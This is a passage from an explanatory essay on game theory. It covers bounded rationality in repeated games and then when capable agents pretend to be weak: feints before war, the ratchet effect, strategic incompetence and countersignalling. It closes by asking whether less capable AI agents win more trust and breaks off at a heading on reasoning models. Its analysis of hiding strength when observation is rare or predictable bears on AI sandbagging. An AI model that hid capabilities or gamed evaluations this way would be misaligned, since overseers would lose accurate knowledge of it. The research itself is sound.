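the game has an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The players may choose their machines at random in this equilibrium. With k = 3, for instance, a game of a million rounds would allow machines with anything from 100 states to a billion billion, and the average payoff would be at least 2.67, provided that a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

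A machine that can count to the last round will defect there unless something prevents it. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the usual method is to "exhaust" the machine. The equilibrium requires a pattern of moves so complicated that the machine needs all its states to follow it and has none left for counting.

A limit on machine size can support cooperation only if it is low enough. In *On complexity as bounded rationality*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) showed that if both machines in an n-round game have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, this threshold is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, discusses this result alongside Neyman's.

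| States each machine may have, for 100 rounds | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both always defect |
| 2 to 99 | Both can cooperate throughout by playing grim trigger |
| 100 up to about 6 × 10²⁹ | Grim trigger fails, but more complicated strategies may allow near-cooperation |
| About 6 × 10²⁹ or more | Both always defect |

The third row is vague because the theorems concern very long games and don't settle what happens at exactly 100 rounds. The outcome in those games depends on whether the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also found that limiting one of the two machines can be enough for cooperation. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a more general version, in which the limit on one machine's states has to grow more slowly than exponentially and both machines need at least as many states as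 there are rounds.

Suppose Row has only two states and plays grim trigger, while Column has no limit. Column's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, which earns Column 302 and Row 297. Row can't improve on this with two states, as long as Column would retaliate against an earlier defection. Row loses 3 in the last round because of the limit, but still earns 197 more in total than it would if both players could reason without limit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a similar equilibrium in which using memory reduces only one player's payoff.

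### How far the machine results can be trusted

These equilibria are vulnerable to mistakes. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern complicated enough to use up a machine's capacity would collapse if either player erred. The simpler grim-trigger equilibrium has the same weakness. If two machines each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance that they get through 100 rounds without an accidental defection is only about 13 per cent.

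The models also limit players less than they seem to, because they restrict only the complexity of a strategy. Ben-Porath distinguishes this from the complexity of choosing the strategy, and suggests imagining players of unlimited ability who have to act through limited devices. Row can work out which simple machine will serve it best, but must then let that machine play. This is closer to handing the warehouse key to a bank than to never having had one. The theorems don't show that an agent too simple to choose well would do equally well.

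Simple strategies can arise through evolution without anyone choosing them. But in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar argues that cooperation did well in Robert Axelrod's simulation because of restrictions on which strategies could compete. In Nachbar's simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, other strategies eventually exploited the cooperative ones and wiped them out, although cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

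However, the result extends beyond one kind of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs a finite automaton with a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that weighs its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Under suitable limits on complexity, cooperation in almost every round is again an equilibrium outcome.

### The tyranny of the weak

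A limited player can sometimes get more than an equal share. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied an infinitely repeated game between a player restricted to finite automata and an unrestricted player, and called their result "the tyranny of the weak".

Gilboa and Samet limit one player to connected automata, which the opponent can steer from any state to any other. Grim trigger doesn't qualify, because nothing the opponent does will bring it back to cooperating. The unrestricted player can therefore experiment on a connected machine without lasting harm. In an endless game, it can take as long as it needs to identify the machine and then play the best response to it. Gilboa and Samet showed that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever machine it faces. The restricted player can predict this strategy and choose its machine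 accordingly.

Here is a connected machine with four states that exploits this in the Prisoners' Dilemma:

| State | Machine's move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

An opponent that always cooperates alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. One that defects whenever the machine cooperates gets 5 once every four rounds and otherwise 0, averaging 1.25. One that always defects gets 1. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the machine defects half the time. The machine's owner then averages 4, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

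Gilboa and Samet compare this to blackmail. The unrestricted player might want to hold out for better terms, but the machine can't change its strategy, so the player would only lose money by holding out. If the machine's owner could revise the strategy during the game, the threat to keep defecting would be harder to believe. The machine commits its owner to a strategy, much as the bet in Schelling's example committed the house buyer to a price.

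The weak player can impose a bad deal on the strong player only because the strong player prefers it to no deal. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no deal can benefit both. Gilboa and Samet found that in such a game, whichever finite automaton the weak player chooses, the unrestricted player can hold the automaton's long-run average payoff down to the weak player's security level, the most that the weak player could guarantee with a fixed move.

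In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If Row could toss a coin every time, it would break even on average. But if Row is a finite automaton that chooses its moves by a fixed rule, it must eventually settle into a predictable pattern. An unrestricted Column works out the pattern and then wins every round, so Row's average payoff falls to −1.

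Column needs a very large advantage to do this. Ben-Porath showed that if Column is also a machine, it gains almost nothing in the long run unless its number of states is exponential in Row's. Row can protect itself by picking a repeating pattern at random. A machine with 20 states can repeat any of about a million patterns of 20 moves, too many for a somewhat bigger machine to prepare for. Limited reasoning doesn't help Row in matching pennies, but it needn't hurt Row much unless its opponent is vastly more capable.

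### Paying to think

A fixed limit is a crude model, since most people could count to 100 if it were worth the trouble. Other models allow any strategy but reduce a player's payoff for using a more complex one.

Suppose each state a machine has beyond its first two lowers its payoff by a fixed amount. Against grim trigger, counting to 100 requires 98 extra states and gains 2, so it isn't worthwhile if the penalty per extra state is more than about 0.02. With 1,000 rounds, a penalty of just over 0.002 is enough to make counting not worthwhile. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) claims more generally that, if using memory lowers a player's payoff at all, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which both players use tit-for-tat.

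Charging for the first two states as well would cause a problem. If both machines play grim trigger, neither ever uses its second state. Row could save money by dropping that state and always cooperating, but Column could then defect without retaliation. According to Ben-Porath, Rubinstein found that when players in an endless game want simple strategies as well as high payoffs, this considerably restricts the strategies that can form an equilibrium. Players who want to save on thinking can therefore lose the retaliation that cooperation depends on, as well as the ability to plan a betrayal.

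A penalty on strategies can even leave a game with no equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* considers rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 1 for a fixed strategy and 2 for one that involves chance. A player who randomises could reduce the penalty by 1 by switching to the fixed move that does best against the opponent. But if both players choose fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by changing.

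Costs can also benefit the player who bears them. In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013), two players each decide whether to factor a large number, that is, to break it down into primes. The payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column factors | Column doesn't factor |
|---|---|---|
| Row factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Row doesn't factor | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Column owns a quantum computer that can factor the number and Row doesn't. Column then has to do the factoring, and Row gets 3. If Row is given a quantum computer too, this outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are two new ones. In one, Row factors the number, and in the other, each player factors it with probability 11/13. Row gets 1 in both, so Seeman concludes that Row would refuse a free quantum computer.

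This depends on Row fearing the worst equilibrium. Seeman also gives a game in which an improvement is certain to leave the player worse off. At first, Row gets 3 in the only equilibrium. A subsidy of 2 on one of Row's moves makes that move its best choice whatever Column does. Column then changes its move, and Row gets 0, even counting the subsidy.

Seeman uses the same reasoning to explain free riding. Two students share credit for ten questions, each of which requires the answer to the previous one, and they can't compare work before the deadline. Both get one point for each question solved by whoever gets further. Effort reduces the stronger student's payoff by 0.1 points per question. It reduces the weaker student's by 0.1 for each of the first seven questions and 1.1 for each one after that, so he would never go past question seven. The stronger student does all ten and gets 9, while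 the weaker one does nothing and gets 10. If the weaker student improved, there would be another equilibrium in which he did all the work and got 9.

As in Gilboa and Samet's results, the advantage disappears when the players' interests are completely opposed. Seeman proves that in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, improving one player's payoffs can't make that player worse off in equilibrium.

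### Cooperating without looking

The limits so far have been on counting or computing, but an agent can also refuse to find out what it would gain by cheating. A friend who agrees to help before asking how long it will take seems more dependable than one who asks first. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this as the envelope game.

In each round, Row receives a sealed envelope showing whether the temptation to defect is low, with probability p, or high. Row may open it or not, and then cooperates or defects. Column sees both choices and either continues or ends the relationship. If Column continues, there is another round with probability w. The payoffs for a round are:

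| Row's choice | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | a | b |
| Defects when the temptation is low | c_l | d |
| Defects when the temptation is high | c_h | d |

Hoffman and colleagues assume that c_h > c_l > a > 0 and b > 0 > d, and that low temptation is more common than high temptation. They also assume that pb + (1 − p)d < 0, so Column would rather have no relationship than one with a Row that cooperates only when the temptation is low.

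A lasting relationship is worth a/(1 − w) to Row. If Column leaves whenever Row looks or defects, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h.

If Column objects only to defection, Row may look, but it must then resist even the high temptation, which requires a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h. When a/(1 − w) falls between the average temptation and c_h, Row can sustain cooperation only by not looking, because it then faces the average temptation every time instead of an occasional very large one.

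Take a = 1, w = 0.8, p = 0.8, c_l = 2 and c_h = 12, with b = 1 and d = −5. The relationship is worth 5 to Row. The average temptation is 4, but the high one is 12. Row's total expected payoffs are then:

| Row's strategy | If Column leaves after a look or a defection | If Column leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
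| Looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always defects | 4 | 4 |

If Column ignored looking, Row would look and defect when the temptation was high. Column would then lose on average, so it wouldn't want the relationship. Because Column leaves if Row looks, Row does better to keep the envelope closed, and both earn 5. There is also an equilibrium in which Row always defects and Column always leaves.

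The players don't have to work this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, with 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of a. Cooperation without looking emerged in some of these populations, and it was stable only if enough players in Column's position left when they saw the other player look. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people may likewise have learned or evolved to feel that calculating is wrong. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a single encounter, where not looking makes someone a more attractive partner.

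### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments with economic games. In the first, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding. In the second, the researchers recorded how long participants spent considering the cost. As the envelope game predicts, participants calculated less when they knew that others could observe how they decided, and observers judged those who cooperated without calculating to be more trustworthy.

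FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed to replicate the result. The attempt was part of a project reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which selected 26 of 41 online experiments from one leading journal, mostly according to how social scientists bet on their chances of replicating. Of those repeated, 54 per cent replicated, and the effects averaged 45 per cent of their original size. The failure leaves the theory with much weaker experimental support, although a single failure doesn't show that the effect is absent.

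Hoffman and colleagues cite another experiment, in which participants read about invented characters who returned a lost wallet. Participants thought better of the characters who did so without hesitating. This shows what people say they admire, but not whom they would trust with their own money.

Hoffman and colleagues discuss evidence that people who decide quickly are more cooperative, which also gives the theory some support. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure and mental fatigue favour selfish choices, and suggests that applying a cooperative habit to an unfamiliar situation may take some effort. If so, an agent with very little capacity to think might not cooperate at all.

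It may also matter what a person with limited attention notices. In experiments with one-shot Prisoners' Dilemmas, *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* found that people who paid more attention to the other player's payoffs cooperated more. The researchers changed where the payoffs appeared on the screen without changing the payoffs themselves, and this altered both where people looked and how often they cooperated. Ignoring one's own temptation may thus help cooperation, while ignoring what happens to the other person seems to harm it. (Experiments on reasoning in language models come later.)

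### Does the other player have to know about the limit?

Nearly all these models assume that each player knows the other's limits. In the 100-round game, suppose that Row has two states and plays grim trigger, but Column is sure that Row can reason without limit. Column expects Row to defect, so it defects from the start. Row gets no benefit from being unable to plan a betrayal. It gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 99.

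Column doesn't have to be certain, however. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation. Suppose Column thinks there is a small chance, μ, that Row is a grim-trigger machine, and otherwise expects Row to defect at once. Column could cooperate until Row defects, and in any case defect in round 100. This would earn 302 against the machine and 99 against the unlimited Row. Always defecting would earn 104 and 100. Cooperating at first is therefore better if

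302μ + 99(1 − μ) > 104μ + 100(1 − μ),

which holds whenever μ is above 1/199, or about half a per cent. Column risks only 1 to gain 198. An unlimited Row that understands this also has reason to cooperate for a while, so a suspicion of limited reasoning can support cooperation even if it is false.

In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop, and backward induction implies that the first player should stop immediately. According to *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, only 0.7 per cent of players did so in the first experiment with a six-move version. Even chess grandmasters, who reason backwards from endgames, cooperate in this game. They can follow the argument, so inability can't be the whole explanation for cooperation. They may doubt that their opponents will follow it, or may care about more than their own winnings.

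Gilboa and Samet's blackmail requires less knowledge. The unrestricted player has to know that it is facing a connected machine, but it can discover which one by experiment. If it thought that the other player could adapt, it might hold out for better terms. The zero-sum result differs because Column can discover Row's pattern during play, so hiding the limit doesn't protect Row for long.

In Seeman's factoring game, Row's lack of a quantum computer helps only if Column takes it into account. Column will leave the number unfactored if it thinks Row is more than 11/13 (about 85 per cent) likely to factor it. If Column is wrong and Row doesn't factor it, both lose 10. Row would do best to acquire the computer in secret. Seeman cites a result by Neyman that a player can't lose in equilibrium by gaining information if the others don't know about it. A secret ability is likewise safe, because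 as long as Column keeps acting as if Row can't factor, Row still gets 3 and has an extra option.

The envelope game depends on Column noticing when Row looks. Suppose Column notices only a share s of looks. With the numbers above, a Row that looks every time and cooperates only when the temptation is low earns

3.2 / [1 − 0.64(1 − s)].

This is less than the 5 Row gets from not looking only if s is above about 0.44. If Column misses more than about 56 per cent of looks, Row gains by looking in secret, and cooperation without looking is no longer an equilibrium. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people can often tell when someone is deliberating, because it slows their responses, enlarges their pupils, raises their heart rate and sometimes makes them blush or stammer. These signs are much harder to detect when someone replies by letter.

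## When do capable agents pretend to be weak?

Capable agents pretend to be weak when others would respond to their strength in a way that hurts them. An enemy might arm itself, an employer might raise its targets, or colleagues might hand over a tedious job. Each capable agent that hides its strength makes apparent weakness less reassuring. Some strong agents instead behave modestly to signal their strength, because modesty can show confidence.

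### Feigning weakness before a war

In a dispute, a state usually wants to look strong, because an opponent that expects to lose a war will concede more to avoid it. But if war comes anyway, the state is better off if its opponent has underestimated it and prepared too little. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) models a state that faces both incentives at once.

State A and State B dispute a prize worth 1. A is either weak or strong, and B doesn't know which. A demands a share of the prize. If B accepts, the dispute ends. If B rejects the demand, it decides whether to arm further, at a cost of k, and then the two go to war. Each side bears the cost of the war, and the winner takes the whole prize.

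Let w be a weak A's chance of winning if B doesn't arm, and w′ its chance if B does. Let s and s′ be the same chances for a strong A. Slantchev assumes that arming is worth its cost only against a strong opponent, so w − w′ < k < s − s′. If B believes that A is strong with probability q, arming is worthwhile when

q(s − s′) + (1 − q)(w − w′) > k,

which is the same as

q > [k − (w − w′)] / [(s − s′) − (w − w′)].

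Suppose B gives up 0.10 in payoff to arm, and arming cuts a weak A's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.25 and a strong A's from 0.70 to 0.45. B then arms if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above a threshold of (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05), or 25 per cent. It has to judge that chance from A's demand.

Slantchev's 2009 draft of the article describes the resulting equilibria in full. A weak A always makes a modest demand. A strong A sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes copies the modest one, which Slantchev calls a feint. Suppose war costs each side 0.02 and A is equally likely to be weak or strong. The modest demand is then 0.42 and the large one 0.57, and one possible equilibrium looks like this:

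| | Modest demand (0.42) | Large demand (0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B rejects it | 20% | 70% |
| Does B arm if it rejects? | No | Yes |
| What a strong A gets from war | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| What a strong A gets on average | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| What a weak A gets on average | 0.392 | 0.332 |

A strong A does equally well with either demand, and in equilibrium it makes the modest one a third of the time to appear weak. A quarter of modest demands therefore come from a strong A, which is the most that B will tolerate without arming. A weak A doesn't bluff with the large demand, because B is too likely to reject it and arm.

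In this example, a strong A would rather fight an armed B, which is worth 0.43 to A, than have B accept its modest demand of 0.42. It makes that demand only because B might reject it and go to war unprepared, which is worth 0.68 to A. A strong A prefers fighting an armed B to a modest deal only if the losses from war are small. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.05, the modest demand would be 0.45, and fighting an armed B would be worth only 0.40 to a strong A. B could then accept every modest demand, and a strong A would feint to get a safe deal rather than to surprise B.

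The next table shows how often a strong A feints if one number in the example changes.

| Change to the example | B arms if its belief that A is strong exceeds | Share of strong As that feint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% |
| Arming costs 0.125 instead of 0.10 | 37.5% | 60% |
| A strong A's chance against an armed B is 0.50 instead of 0.45 | 33% | 50% |
| A strong A's chance against an unarmed B is 0.80 instead of 0.70 | 17% | 20% |
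| A is strong with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 25% | 8% |

The fourth row is surprising, because a strong A feints less often when it has more to gain from surprise. B also has more to lose in that case, so it arms on a weaker suspicion. In the last row, strong As are so common that only a few can hide among the weak ones before B becomes suspicious enough to arm. (The draft's text states this last result the other way round, but its formula gives the figure here.)

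In a second version of the model, both sides choose how hard to fight, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose effort is equally hard for B and a strong A, and so hard for a weak A that it doesn't fight at all. If B knows that A is strong, each side wins half the time and gets 0.25 after subtracting its effort. If B thinks A is only 25 per cent likely to be strong, B makes less effort, and a strong A wins 80 per cent of the time and gets 0.64. B also expects to win 80 per cent of the time, because it would certainly beat a weak A. Scholars often blame wars on this sort of mutual optimism, but here a strong A benefits from B's belief and has no reason to correct it.

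### The Chinese army in Korea

Slantchev uses the model to explain China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, the American government had to decide whether to stop its forces at the 38th parallel or send them into North Korea. It judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because it saw few military preparations. China had not sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River, readied Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy.

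In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 United Nations troops. The actual number of Chinese troops was more than 300,000. They had marched over mountain roads and hidden themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had orders to stand still when an aircraft appeared. The United Nations forces began an offensive on 24 November, and a massive Chinese counterattack defeated it.

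China hid its army, which is puzzling if it wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, because an army that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Schelling remarked on this puzzle in the 1960s. Slantchev argues that revealing the army would have made it less effective if deterrence failed, because American aircraft might have destroyed it before it could fight, and the United States might have sent more troops. China therefore gave up some chance of preventing the war to improve its chance of winning.

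This explanation fits the events, but the case helped inspire the model, so it can't also serve as a test of it. Some scholars argue instead that China's threats were credible and that the Americans wrongly dismissed them. Others argue that China wanted to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev disputes both views.

If Slantchev is right, an observer can't conclude that a state is weak just because it hasn't made a costly show of strength. The model could also explain secret defensive alliances, which can't deter an attacker but may leave the attacker unprepared for the ally's help. It also suggests that democracies might be at a disadvantage if public debate reveals whether their leaders are willing to fight. In the example, a weak A can safely demand only 0.32 if B knows it is weak. A strong A that B knows is strong must accept at least a 74 per cent chance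 of war, instead of 70 per cent, to demand 0.57. Slantchev deduces the democracy argument from the model and doesn't test it against actual crises.

### Avoiding extra work

Workers and firms may hide their productivity from whoever sets their targets. If a good year raises their targets for every later year, they may be better off without it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a ministry pays a factory 10 a year for meeting a target of 100 units and another 10 for reaching 120. Making 100 units costs the factory 2, and making 120 costs it 8. If the factory ever makes 120, the ministry raises the target to 120 from the next year and pays only 10 for meeting it. The factory's total profit depends on when it reveals what it can do:

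| Years the arrangement lasts | Makes 120 from the start | Makes 100 until the last year, then 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 |
| 10 | 30 | 84 |

The factory does best to hide its capacity until the last year, when the ministry can no longer use the information. Before that, it looks just like a factory that can't make more than 100. If the ministry could commit to keeping the target at 100, the factory would make 120 every year. But after seeing 120 units once, the ministry could get the same output for 10 less by raising the target, so the factory has reason to doubt a promise not to raise it.

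People can also play dumb to avoid a chore. Kingsuwankul, Rott and Oostrom (2026), in *Strategic Incompetence and Gender Stereotypes*, tested this in a laboratory in Lyon with 492 participants and analysed the 440 who were in groups of two men and two women. Participants took a quiz but did not learn their scores. The top two scorers in each group counted as high ability. Each participant privately estimated their chance of being in the top half, and an accurate estimate improved their chance of a reward.

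Each group then chose one member to make an investment. The investment succeeded 75 per cent of the time if a high-ability member made it and 25 per cent of the time otherwise. Every member received 240 points if it succeeded and 160 if it failed, but the investor lost 100 points either way. Each member therefore earned more on average when someone else invested, especially someone of high ability. Before voting, all four members told the others how likely they were to be of high ability.

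Participants claimed less ability than they privately believed they had. In the first round with a neutral quiz, for instance, they put their chance of being in the top half at 61 per cent on average but told their group 40 per cent. Understating their ability helped them avoid the job, since about 95 per cent of groups chose the member who claimed the most. These claims are cheap talk, and fully rational players would ignore them because everyone has a reason to understate. Participants discounted the claims, privately rating one another as more able than claimed, but still used them to decide whom to vote for.

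The experiment had no comparison in which members wanted to be chosen, so some of the understatement may have been ordinary modesty. Participants also did not understate their ability more in the second round, when everyone took a quiz on a different type of topic, though the researchers had expected experience to have that effect.

The researchers also expected people to play dumb more where a stereotype made it believable. Some quizzes covered topics such as cooking, at which participants expected women to do better, and others covered topics such as repairs, at which they expected men to do better. Men and women actually scored about the same. Their claims hardly differed in the first round, but in the second they did:

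| Type of quiz in the second round | Average chance of high ability claimed by men | Average chance claimed by women |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46% | 38% |
| Stereotypically female | 26% | 40% |
| Stereotypically male | 41% | 26% |

Most of this gap came from participants' private beliefs about their own ability. Men's estimates of their ability on stereotypically female quizzes fell from 59 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second, and women's on stereotypically male quizzes fell from 48 to 36 per cent. Allowing for these beliefs reduces the gap on female quizzes from 14 points to 4.5, which could easily be chance, and on male quizzes from 15 points to 6. Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that men and women played dumb to a similar extent, but that people whose sex was disfavoured by the stereotype came to believe the stereotype. Someone who claims to be bad at a job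 may be mistaken rather than pretending, and their colleagues will find it hard to tell which.

### Lying low before a contest

*Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) models a newcomer who is about to compete with an established rival and can show off beforehand or keep quiet. Everyone knows the rival's talent, but only the newcomer knows their own. The newcomer can reveal it through a display that is hard to produce, such as a dazzling presentation, but easier for more talented people. The two then compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort, as in the second version of Slantchev's model.

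The newcomer wants the incumbent to make little effort, and the incumbent tries hardest against an equal. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and a unit of effort costs the incumbent 1 and the newcomer c. If the incumbent knows c, its optimal effort is c/(1 + c)².

| Newcomer's cost of effort (c) | Incumbent's effort |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.188 |
| 1/10 | 0.083 |

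A newcomer who is about as good as the incumbent should hide their ability, but one who is ten times as good would like the incumbent to know it and give up. Denter and colleagues illustrate this with a mystery swimmer in a race against top high-school athletes. Mark Spitz, a former Olympic champion well past his prime, should hide his identity, because the students would train harder if they knew they were racing him. Michael Phelps should leak his, because the students would see that they had no chance.

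A very weak newcomer would also like the incumbent to know the truth and relax. But displays are hardest for weak newcomers, so they can't credibly show that they are weak. In the equilibrium that Denter and colleagues find, only exceptionally talented newcomers show off, if any do. Everyone else keeps quiet, including newcomers who are somewhat better than the incumbent. The incumbent can therefore infer from silence that a newcomer is not exceptional, but not that the newcomer is weak.

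Social norms can increase the number of people who keep quiet about their talent. Denter and colleagues show that a norm against showing off raises the contestants' total effort, because it leaves weaker rivals in doubt about their chances. But it also makes the better contestant less likely to win. A school that wants its pupils to work hard may benefit from such a norm, while a company looking for exceptional talent would not.

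### Modesty as a sign of strength

In that contest, the strongest newcomers show off to discourage a rival. When someone is trying to impress an employer, though, the strongest may keep quiet. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?*. It can happen when the observer has some other evidence of ability, even if it is imperfect.

In one example, workers of low, medium and high ability produce 400, 700 and 900, and there are as many low workers as high ones. Medium and high workers had good grades at school and can mention them in an interview at no cost. Low workers had poor grades, and lying about their grades costs them at least 300 because they might get caught. The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who always recommends high workers, recommends medium workers half the time and never recommends low workers.

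Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium workers mention their grades, and pays each applicant what they seem to be worth. A medium worker who mentions their grades gets 700. One who doesn't will be taken for a high worker if their recommendation is good and a low worker if it is bad, for an average of 650, so mentioning them is safer. A high worker gets 700 by mentioning good grades and 900 by saying nothing. So only medium workers mention their grades, as the interviewer believed, and high and low workers both keep quiet.

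High workers can gain by keeping quiet even if the boss is sometimes wrong. If low workers get a good recommendation a quarter of the time and high workers get a bad one equally often, a high worker who keeps quiet can expect 712.5, slightly more than 700. A medium worker who keeps quiet can still expect only 650. But if good grades cost medium workers more than 50, they would stop getting them, and high workers could no longer stand out by keeping quiet.

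Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea with students in eight 16-person sessions. Players drew a skill level and chose a good or bad grade, and a computer paid them according to their grade and a test score. In four sessions the test score was correlated with skill, so in equilibrium high-skill players should choose bad grades. In the other four the score was random, so high-skill players should choose good grades. They received a small bonus for a good grade in all eight sessions.

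| Share choosing a good grade | First round | Last three rounds | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| High players, informative test | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| Medium players, informative test | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| High players, uninformative test | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium players, uninformative test | 78% | 95% | 100% |

Many high players thus learned to give up the bonus when the test was informative. But behaviour was still far from the equilibrium, and the sessions varied widely. In one session with an informative test, high players chose good grades 96 per cent of the time overall. A computer set the pay, so the experiment shows that some people learn to countersignal, but not whether human employers would recognise countersignalling.

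Countersignallers want observers to recognise their strength, while a state that feints wants its opponent to miss it. An observer who sees only that an agent isn't trying to impress can't tell either one from a weak agent. In the countersignalling model, the boss's recommendation separates the strong from the weak.

### Weakening oneself to look strong

A strong agent may even weaken itself to show its strength, like the deer with outsized antlers in the handicap principle. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich, 2022) applies this principle to states. In its model, a state can reduce its own ability to fight when it makes an ultimatum. This can signal strength if a strong state can still fight well with the handicap and a weak one can't.

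Suppose the state demands a prize worth 1 and war costs it 0.1. A handicap reduces a strong state's chance of winning a war from 0.90 to 0.85 and a weak state's from 0.50 to 0.20. The opponent gives in 50 per cent of the time if it sees no handicap and 65 per cent of the time if it sees one.

| | Without the handicap | With the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state expects | 0.90 | 0.913 |
| Weak state expects | 0.70 | 0.685 |

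Only the strong state gains by handicapping itself, so the opponent is right to take the handicap as a sign of strength. The signal works only if some risk of war remains, because weak states would handicap themselves too if the opponent always gave in to a handicapped state.

Reich points out that Slantchev assumes the opposite about who suffers more. In the first example in this section, B's arming reduces a strong A's chance of winning by 0.25 and a weak A's by only 0.05, so a strong A has more reason to avoid provoking B to arm. In Reich's model, it is mainly weak states that lose fighting ability, so a strong state has less to lose by displaying its strength.

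Reich's historical example is Abraham Lincoln's delay in freeing slaves in Confederate territory. After heavy Union defeats in the summer of 1862, Lincoln proposed a proclamation to his cabinet. Secretary of State William Seward warned that Britain and France would see it as a desperate attempt to start a slave revolt and might intervene for the Confederacy. Lincoln agreed to wait for a victory and issued the proclamation after the battle of Antietam. In Reich's view, Lincoln was showing that the Union could win without the proclamation.

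The reaction supports Seward's reading of foreign opinion. Even after Antietam, British newspapers mocked the proclamation as Lincoln's "last card", and two senior ministers renewed their calls for action. It is less clear that waiting made the Union look strong. Foreign governments could see that Lincoln had not freed the slaves, but they may not have known that he was ready to and was waiting. The victory at Antietam also pushed Britain away from intervention, so it is hard to tell what the delay contributed.

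### What makes pretence likely

Pretending to be weak is worthwhile only if others can respond to strength in ways that hurt the agent. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes a similar point about states that hide hostile aims. A state has a reason to look friendly only if a distrustful neighbour could protect itself at the state's expense, for example by arming. Otherwise, the state does better to look determined and win concessions. Similarly, a factory has no reason to hide its capacity from a ministry that can't change its target.

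Pretence is more likely when it leads to a single large payoff. A large enough payoff makes a long wait worthwhile, as with Row on probation, and if there is only one, the agent doesn't have to preserve its disguise afterwards. China could surprise the United Nations forces on this scale only once, but they were already retreating by the time they knew the size of its army. An agent that expects to need the same disguise again has to consider what it would lose by revealing itself.

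Pretending to be weak is easier when observation is rare. The Chinese troops mostly had to hide from aircraft in daylight, so they could march at night. Pretending is also easier when observation is predictable, even if it is frequent. Factory managers who know when inspectors are coming can slow the machines for the day, but if inspectors might come at any time, the managers have to run the machines slowly all year.

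Whether an agent pretends to be weak also depends on how much it loses by underperforming, which can be very little. Participants in the Lyon experiment could claim to be incompetent without losing anything, whereas a strong state that makes a modest demand gives up part of the prize if its opponent accepts. In the ratchet example, a factory that makes 100 units instead of 120 loses a bonus of 10 in the first year, but it saves 6 in effort and keeps its target low in every later year. It could pretend for decades without needing a large reward at the end. A long record of poor performance is therefore weak evidence of inability if performing well would have brought the agent mostly extra work.

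## Do less capable AI agents win more trust from other agents?

Many AI agents now run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions, negotiate and explain their moves. Researchers can run the same game with these agents hundreds of times. Less capable agents might win more trust if capable ones make worse partners, if an agent gains by visibly disarming, or if agents believe claims of weakness. Researchers have run many experiments on how capable agents treat their partners and a few on disarmament and other commitments, but there seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether language-model agents reward a claim of weakness.

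### Do models that reason cooperate less?

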